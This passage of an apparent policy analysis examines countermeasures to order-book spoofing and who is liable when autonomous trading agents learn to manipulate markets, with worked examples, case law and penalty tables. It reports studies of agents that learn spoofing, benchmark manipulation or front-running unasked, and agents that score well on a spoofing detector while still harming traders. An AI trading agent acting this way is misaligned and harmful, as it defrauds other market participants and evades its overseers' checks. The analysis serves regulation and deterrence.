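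A minimum resting time stops traders from cancelling an order for a set period, such as its first five seconds. None of these simulations tests such a rule, but two include slower spoofers. Liu and colleagues found that slow spoofers could lose heavily even in a continuous market, because they didn't cancel in time. But in Gu and colleagues' study, the slow spoofer still made money, and the fast one earned only 13 to 35% more. This is probably because far fewer traders arrived between the spoofer's visits in that market, so a false bid could stay in place longer without being filled. A resting time that deters spoofing in a busy share may therefore be too short for a quiet one.

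If someone fills the whole false bid in the invented share and the price then falls by five cents, the spoofer loses €500. An 8% chance of this while the bid rests is enough to cancel the €40 gain. The pension fund bears less of the cost because it wants the shares anyway. The honest market maker bidding for 6,000 shares would lose €300 from the same fall, so it would probably bid for fewer shares or at a lower price. This would make the market less liquid and therefore, on Gu and colleagues' evidence, easier to spoof.

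#### Cancellation fees

A fee of 0.4 cents for each cancelled share would cost the spoofer €40 for withdrawing its 10,000 shares, exactly what the spoof earns. But the honest market maker would pay €24 every time it moved its bid for 6,000 shares. It makes €40 when it buys 1,000 shares at €9.99 and sells them at €10.03, so two price changes would cost more than that profit.

The exchange could charge only for cancellations beyond a certain multiple of the shares traded. In this example, the spoofer cancels ten shares for each one it sells and the market maker cancels six, so an allowance of seven would exempt the market maker. The fee would then apply to only 3,000 of the spoofer's shares and would have to be about 1.3 cents per share to offset the gain. A spoofer could also exploit the allowance by trading a few thousand shares honestly so that it could cancel more without paying the fee.

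#### Concealing part of the book

Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman have proposed "cloaking", in which the exchange hides a set number of the best price levels on each side of the book. Suppose it hid one level of the invented share's book. Traders would see bids from €9.99 downwards but not the 300 shares at €10.00. The spoofer's false bid at €9.99 would still be visible, but the spoofer couldn't see how many shares were left to protect it. If someone sold 300 shares, the false bid would become the best bid. It would then be hidden, so it could no longer mislead anyone, and it would be the next to trade.

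A spoofer could try to discover the hidden prices by sending small test orders. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the effort and risk of probing outweighed the gains. They found that cloaking can reduce manipulation and benefit the market, but only under certain conditions, because honest traders also learn less from the book. For example, an honest trader who wanted to buy 300 of the invented shares wouldn't know they were on offer at €10.02.

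Traders who use the order book can also protect themselves by ignoring some of the orders and adjusting their own prices to correct for errors in what they infer from the book. This needs no agreement between exchanges, and each trader has a reason to do it because it keeps the savings.

### Moving to other kinds of manipulation

A manipulator who can no longer profit from spoofing may switch to another form of misconduct. The reward for misconduct then falls only by the difference in profit between the two. If spoofing would earn a net $40,000 a day and spreading false news $25,000, preventing the spoofing reduces the reward by only $15,000.

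Spreading false news is a cheap alternative, and AI may have made it more effective. The AFM cites the company Profound's analysis of 680 million citations by AI systems, which found that major systems often rely on unverified posts on sites such as Reddit. The AFM is concerned that someone could plant false claims on these sites to influence trading models that use the AI systems' answers. None of the market-design measures above would prevent this.

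Still, false news is an imperfect substitute for spoofing. A program can repeat a spoof thousands of times, but an account that spreads several false rumours soon loses its audience. Its posts also remain as evidence, and showing that a statement was false is usually easier than showing that a trader planned to cancel a bid. A firm that earns a little from each of many spoofs probably couldn't replace all of that income with rumours.

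A manipulator might find it easier to keep using orders but change where or how it places them. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that if large, liquid shares became harder to spoof, smaller ones would be attractive targets. Gu and colleagues also cite research on "cross-market" spoofing, in which false orders in one currency market move the price in a related one. The researchers found this feasible in some pairs of markets and hard to detect. A filter that checks for a false bid and a sale in the same order book would miss it. Manipulators could also disguise their false orders as market making, though in the experiment described earlier, those who did so lost most of their influence on prices.

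Learning agents may shift to other conduct without anyone intending it. If a designer makes spoofing unrewarding, training still favours the most profitable strategy that remains. The AFM describes one possibility, in which an agent learns to recognise a large investor's steady buying and buys first, making the investor pay more. This requires neither false orders nor inside information, so an agent strictly banned from manipulation might still do it. A similar shift may explain why the fast traders kept losing money alongside Byrd's guided agents.

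No study has yet measured how much misconduct would move elsewhere if trading agents refused to spoof. An exchange that introduced this constraint could look for such a shift by comparing large investors' trading costs before and after, in the shares of both small and large companies. If spoofing alerts fell but those costs did not, that would suggest that the misconduct had moved or that the alerts had not been measuring the harm.

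## Who is responsible, and what supervisors can require

A fine deters manipulation only if there is someone to fine. A person who spoofs by hand is an obvious defendant. But when a trading agent learns to spoof on its own, its owner may have asked only for profit, its programmer may never have thought about spoofing, and courts cannot fine software.

### When nobody intended the spoof

Byrd observes that, under the CFTC's guidance, a trading agent can spoof by accident, although a human trader apparently can't. Suppose a firm trains an agent to sell shares at the best price, and the agent learns to place the false bid for 10,000 of the invented shares. The American clause requires intent to cancel, which nobody at the firm had because nobody there knew about the bid. Even if the agent's plan meets Ashton's definition of intent, the CFTC can't charge the agent, because it is not a person.

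Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman simulated a trader that profits from moving a benchmark, and they built a legal argument on this gap. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) explains that American manipulation law mainly requires a manipulative act and scienter, a guilty state of mind that he equates with intent. Either may be hard to prove against a learning agent. The team's agent was rewarded only for profit, and it learned to move the benchmark under two training methods. Every trade was real, so it isn't obvious which ones a prosecutor should call manipulative.

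Such an agent may also go unreported. The other traders in the simulated market gained from its losses, so they had no reason to complain. The people it harmed had money tied to the benchmark and might never look at the orders.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, extended the argument to securities law more broadly in a five-part series in the summer of 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, the second article argues that liability, disclosure and enforcement depend on tracing conduct to people and judging their intent and control. An agent that plans and acts for long periods without direction undermines this. The third article, which Davis Polk also summarises, applies the point to manipulation and spoofing. In September, Hall (2026) noted that the series had treated systems with manipulative strategies "no human designed" as hypothetical. Ropes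 & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty under Section 10(b), the main American ban on securities fraud, and under the wire fraud statute.

These lawyers are right about the doctrine, but nobody knows how often the problem will arise. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes that spoofing by agents "arises often", but it relies on simulations, several of them designed to make spoofing possible.

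In the EU, the gap is mainly in criminal law. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation does not mention intent for misleading orders, and the maximum administrative fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. The directive on criminal penalties, however, only requires countries to punish manipulation that is serious and intentional. National law can also limit administrative fines. Germany, for example, fines manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly careless.

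Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four ways AI can be involved. It can be the victim of a manipulator, cause harm through an ordinary malfunction, serve a person who misuses it, or manipulate autonomously. Traditional criminal law fits deliberate misuse best. For the other three, Azzutti recommends a harm-centred definition of manipulation and several layers of criminal and administrative liability.

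Azzutti's earlier work, *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, argues that EU law fails to make wrongdoers bear the cost of manipulation, so the market bears it. He proposed more uniform liability rules, more power for ESMA, and "bounty-hunters" to add private enforcement to that of the authorities. Bounties might help with the benchmark trader, whose immediate counterparties have no reason to report it.

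Insider dealing raises a similar question. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) finds it uncertain whom the law should treat as having the inside information, and who is responsible for the trades, when a self-learning algorithm acts autonomously.

### Duties that already apply to the firm

The main reply to these arguments is that supervisors regularly punish firms for harm that nobody intended. In 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million under the market access rule without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. British regulators also did not need to show intent when they fined Citigroup for the mistyped basket.

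A supervisor could treat a learned spoof the same way. CFTC rules require registered firms to supervise their trading diligently, and a firm can break this duty even if the CFTC proves no other offence. In the EU, the testing and monitoring duties in RTS 6 apply whether or not an agent's orders amount to manipulation. The AFM likewise holds that firms remain fully accountable for their systems, including complex and self-learning ones.

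Recklessness is enough for liability in some of the remaining cases. It doesn't satisfy the spoofing clause, but it does satisfy a separate CFTC rule against manipulative and deceptive schemes, and federal appeals courts generally accept it for fraud under Section 10(b). The published simulations make recklessness easier to prove, because a firm that now lets a learning agent place limit orders in pursuit of a profit target, without any test, is ignoring a well-known risk. In 2012, such a firm could plausibly have said that nobody had foreseen that the agent would spoof.

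A firm can also learn about its agent's behavior after release. If a broker warns a firm that its agent has triggered 99 spoofing alarms, and the firm keeps running the agent, it can hardly claim that later spoofs were accidental. It might still argue that the alarms were false, so the warning should include the orders that triggered them.

Trading records are weaker evidence of intent when a learning agent, rather than a person, chose the orders. According to *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024), the FCA may infer manipulative intent from orders and trades when it has no other evidence. But a learning agent's orders and trades don't show what anyone at the firm wanted.

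The phrase "vanishing defendant" in the title of Hall's second article therefore overstates the remaining gap, but the gap still matters to victims. Private plaintiffs also have to prove scienter, and they usually can't sue a firm for poor supervision alone. The supervisor might fine the firm millions while the buyers of the 1,000 invented shares never recover their €30. Some proprietary traders also aren't registered with the CFTC, so its supervision rule doesn't cover them.

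### The programmer who went on trial

Jitesh Thakkar ran a small software company near Chicago. The British trader Navinder Sarao paid it about $24,000 for a custom program to trade futures on the S&P 500 index. One function kept an order at the back of the queue for its price. If a trader used it for the false bid of 10,000 shares at €9.99, the program would add one share to the bid whenever someone else bid at that price. An order loses its place in the queue when its size increases, so the new bid would move ahead and the false bid would be even less likely to trade.

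Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and agreed to give up almost $12.9 million. In 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At trial in April 2019, the judge dismissed the conspiracy charge because the evidence did not show an agreement between the two men. The jury could not agree on the other charges, though ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case.

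The outcome shows how hard such a case is to win, though it set no precedent on what a programmer must know to be convicted. Thakkar built his program for one trader, and its most suspicious function had little obvious use for someone who wanted their orders filled. A company that trains a general-purpose language model knows far less about what any customer plans to do with it. Prosecutors would probably need evidence that the company knew about the spoofing and chose to help.

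Regulators can also reach designers through registration. At FINRA member firms, the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm must register as securities traders. In Britain, a regulated firm must confirm every year that the people who approve and monitor its trading algorithms are fit for the job. Under both rules, designers have a professional status they can lose, but neither rule covers model developers outside the financial industry.

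### How large the penalties have been

Penalties in American spoofing cases have ranged from a few million dollars to almost a billion:

| Defendant | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia and Panther Energy Trading (CFTC) | 2013 | $2.8 million |
| Oystacher and 3Red Trading | 2016 | $2.5 million |
| Tower Research Capital | 2019 | $67.4 million |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2020 | $920.2 million |

JPMorgan's traders placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and Treasury futures over about eight years. The bank paid a $436.4 million penalty and $311.7 million in compensation for victims, and surrendered $172.0 million in profits.

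If the surrendered profits are a fair estimate of the bank's gain, it paid 5.3 times what it gained. Under the formula *G* − *p* × *F* − *C*, with no cost of obtaining an agent, a payment of that size makes spoofing unprofitable only if the chance of eventually being caught is at least 19%. Someone who expected a 10% chance would still profit on average, though prison sentences and lost clients further deter people and banks.

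None of these cases involved an agent that had learned to spoof by itself. If a firm could blame its agent, the authorities might charge the firm only with poor supervision, and it might pay much less. This gives a dishonest firm a reason to train an agent on profit alone and avoid finding out how it makes money.

### What a supervisor could demand

More duties do not necessarily produce better constraints. Azzutti worries that firms will use internal controls only to demonstrate compliance, and will mostly test how profitable an algorithm would have been rather than whether it might commit market abuse. Surveillance systems are expensive, so a firm may prefer a cheaper one that satisfies an inspector. The proposals below differ in how far they correct these problems.

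#### Registration before use

India has gone furthest in registering private customers' algorithms. SEBI issued rules in February 2025 that took full effect in April 2026. Brokers need an exchange's approval for the algorithms they offer, and each order must carry an identifier for the algorithm behind it. If users can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. Customers who write their own algorithms must register them through their broker if the algorithms send more than ten orders a second, the threshold the exchanges set.

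Registration gives a firm a reason to document its agent and have the agent's constraint ready before release. It works best for fixed programs, because the approved version is the one that trades. A learning agent may behave differently within weeks, and a language model's supplier may update it without telling the broker. A firm could also submit a cautious version and retrain it later, or delay a needed safety fix to avoid registering again. Approval should therefore depend on passing a set of tests that the exchange can repeat without notice.

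The threshold would also miss some spoofing, because a customer could carry out the invented spoof once a second and stay well below it. A threshold based on how much an agent cancels relative to what it trades would target spoofing better than one based on speed.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed a stricter rule, Regulation AT, which would have required some traders to register and given the agency access to their source code. Firms objected that sharing the code would endanger their trade secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Source code would have revealed little about how a neural network behaves, because most of its behaviour comes from training.

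#### A named sponsor for every agent

The AFM proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a person or company as its "sponsor-of-record". Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. Suppose a customer's agent starts 50 others, each of which places one order and shuts down. Under the inheritance rule, all 50 would trace back to the same sponsor, so an investigator wouldn't have to establish who controlled each one.

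Naming a sponsor for each agent makes it harder to hide behind a chain of software, but it creates an incentive only if the sponsor has something to lose. A firm could pay a shell company with €1,000 in its account to sponsor its agents, and the register would look complete. Supervisors could prevent this by requiring the sponsor to hold capital or insurance in proportion to the agent's order limits, and to have the power to stop the agent.

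A sponsor also needs to know what it is responsible for. Under the AFM's proposal, supervisors would know whom to ask about spoofing that a trading agent has learned, but the proposal would not by itself make that spoofing an offence.

#### Mandatory detectors and credit for good faith

Byrd wants to help responsible practitioners avoid building agents that spoof unintentionally. A supervisor could build on his method by requiring firms to train their agents against a spoofing detector. If an agent spoofed anyway, the supervisor could treat a firm that had done this training as having acted in good faith. This would reward firms for acting before any harm occurs, and small firms that couldn't afford to develop a detector could use a shared one.

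The danger is that firms would aim for a low score. Byrd's reranked agent had one, yet the fast traders in its market still lost heavily. A firm with such an agent would earn the credit and might have no reason to investigate those losses. If everyone trained against the same detector, the whole market would share its blind spots.

The credit should therefore depend on tests the firm has not seen and on whether other traders still lose money. It should also reduce only the penalty. If the firm has to return the profit from every spoof, whether or not it acted in good faith, it has less to gain from a detector that misses some of them.

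#### Strict liability for outcomes

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if the firm was careful. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, came close to this. According to Rauterberg, it would have removed the scienter requirement for anyone who deploys an AI that breaks the securities laws, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the breach. Rauterberg points out that this exception turns the rule into something like a negligence standard, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025.

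The exception strongly affects whether a firm chooses a real or a cosmetic constraint. Suppose an unconstrained agent does €1 million of harm a year. A working filter costs €150,000 and reduces the harm to €100,000, while a cosmetic one costs €20,000 and reduces it to €950,000. The table gives the firm's expected annual cost, with the cheapest option in the last column.

| Liability rule | Working filter | Cosmetic filter | No filter | Cheapest |
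|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, supervisors detect all harm | €250,000 | €970,000 | €1,000,000 | Working |
| Strict, supervisors detect 10% | €160,000 | €115,000 | €100,000 | None |
| Any filter counts as reasonable steps, all harm detected | €150,000 | €20,000 | €1,000,000 | Cosmetic |
| Only a tested, working filter counts, all harm detected | €150,000 | €970,000 | €1,000,000 | Working |

Strict liability gives the firm a reason to care about results, because an attractive report doesn't reduce what it owes. But it works only if supervisors detect most of the harm or multiply the damages to make up for what they miss. If they detected only 10%, the firm would have to pay ten times the harm in each detected case, which might bankrupt a small firm after one honest mistake. Letting firms defend themselves by showing they took reasonable steps avoids that, but if inspectors accept any filter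 as a reasonable step, a firm's best choice is a cosmetic one.

When detection is poor, inspecting the filter directly works better than waiting for harm. In the second row, a firm would install the working filter if inspections cost firms without it more than €60,000 a year on average. Rauterberg favours a similar shift from severe punishment after the fact towards supervision with milder sanctions. This would also cover harmful trading that shows no sign of malice, but a large firm may treat mild sanctions as a running cost.

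### Where the rules stood in 2026

American regulators have mostly applied older rules to agents. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their existing obligations apply whatever technology they use. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology with customers, though it was more about conflicts of interest than manipulation. FINRA's 2026 oversight report addresses agents more directly, suggesting that firms consider where a person should oversee them, how to record their actions and decisions, and which guardrails should limit them. The suggestions are not binding, but a firm that ignored them would find it harder to defend its supervision after an incident.

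In the EU, ESMA's February 2026 briefing on retesting is non-binding, and the AI Act does not list trading among its high-risk uses. Azzutti proposes requirements for trading AI that rise with its risk, which would end the principle that the same rules apply to every technology. He argues that an agent that changes itself may be hard for even its developers to understand, let alone a supervisor working from a description of it. The AFM's 2026 proposals are also non-binding priorities for debate. The AFM wants clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale, and it plans to align its approach with other European regulators.

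The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework, including the personal accountability of senior managers. Firms can therefore choose their own constraints, but they have to guess what the FCA would regard as adequate.

A market-wide kill switch, an idea from the Bank of England, would reduce damage but wouldn't show who caused it. American share markets already have a version that applies whatever the cause. Trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, pauses again at 13%, and stops for the day at 20%. Stopping only AI agents would require a way to tell their orders from everyone else's, which again means identifiers and a sponsor for each agent. Without them, the Bank could stop either everyone or only the agents whose owners had honestly declared them.

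### Broker, developer and customer

At a retail broker, the customer, the broker and the model's developer are usually three separate parties. Their likely positions under current law depend on who knew what:

| What happens | Customer | Broker | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a spoof and the agent places it | Liable, because the intent is the customer's | Liable if its checks or surveillance were inadequate | Probably not liable unless it knowingly helped |
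| The customer asks for a good price and the agent spoofs unasked | Probably outside the American clause, less clearly outside the European test | Liable for inadequate checks, and more exposed if it supplied the agent | No clear liability to market supervisors |
| The agent does it again after the broker warns the customer | Can hardly deny intent or recklessness | Exposed for letting the agent continue | Depends on whether anyone told it |

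When the agent spoofs without being asked, the customer gains €40, the broker earns its usual income and the developer collects a subscription, but it's possible that none of them committed the offence. The AFM suggests that responsibility should remain with those who "design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from" an agent. This list covers all three but doesn't say how they should divide responsibility, so each could blame the others.

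The buyers would probably recover little from the developer. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes purely financial losses. The European Commission also dropped a proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

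A workable rule would make the broker pay first and let it recover money from the others by contract. The broker is already supervised, sees the orders and can stop them. SEBI's rules similarly treat the broker as the principal and an outside algorithm provider as its agent. Having to pay first would give the broker a reason to test each model before connecting it, and to refuse developers who don't announce updates. The customer should still have to return the €40, and a customer who asked for the spoof should also pay the fine.

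The contract with the developer would need to cover evidence as well as money. The AFM warns that firms may be unable to reconstruct an order if outside suppliers don't provide adequate logs, version control and access to source data. To show that the developer caused the false bid, a broker would have to establish which model version chose it.

The drawback is that brokers might respond by accepting only two or three models from companies rich enough to reimburse them. These models would probably be well tested, but a flaw in any one would affect even more accounts at once.
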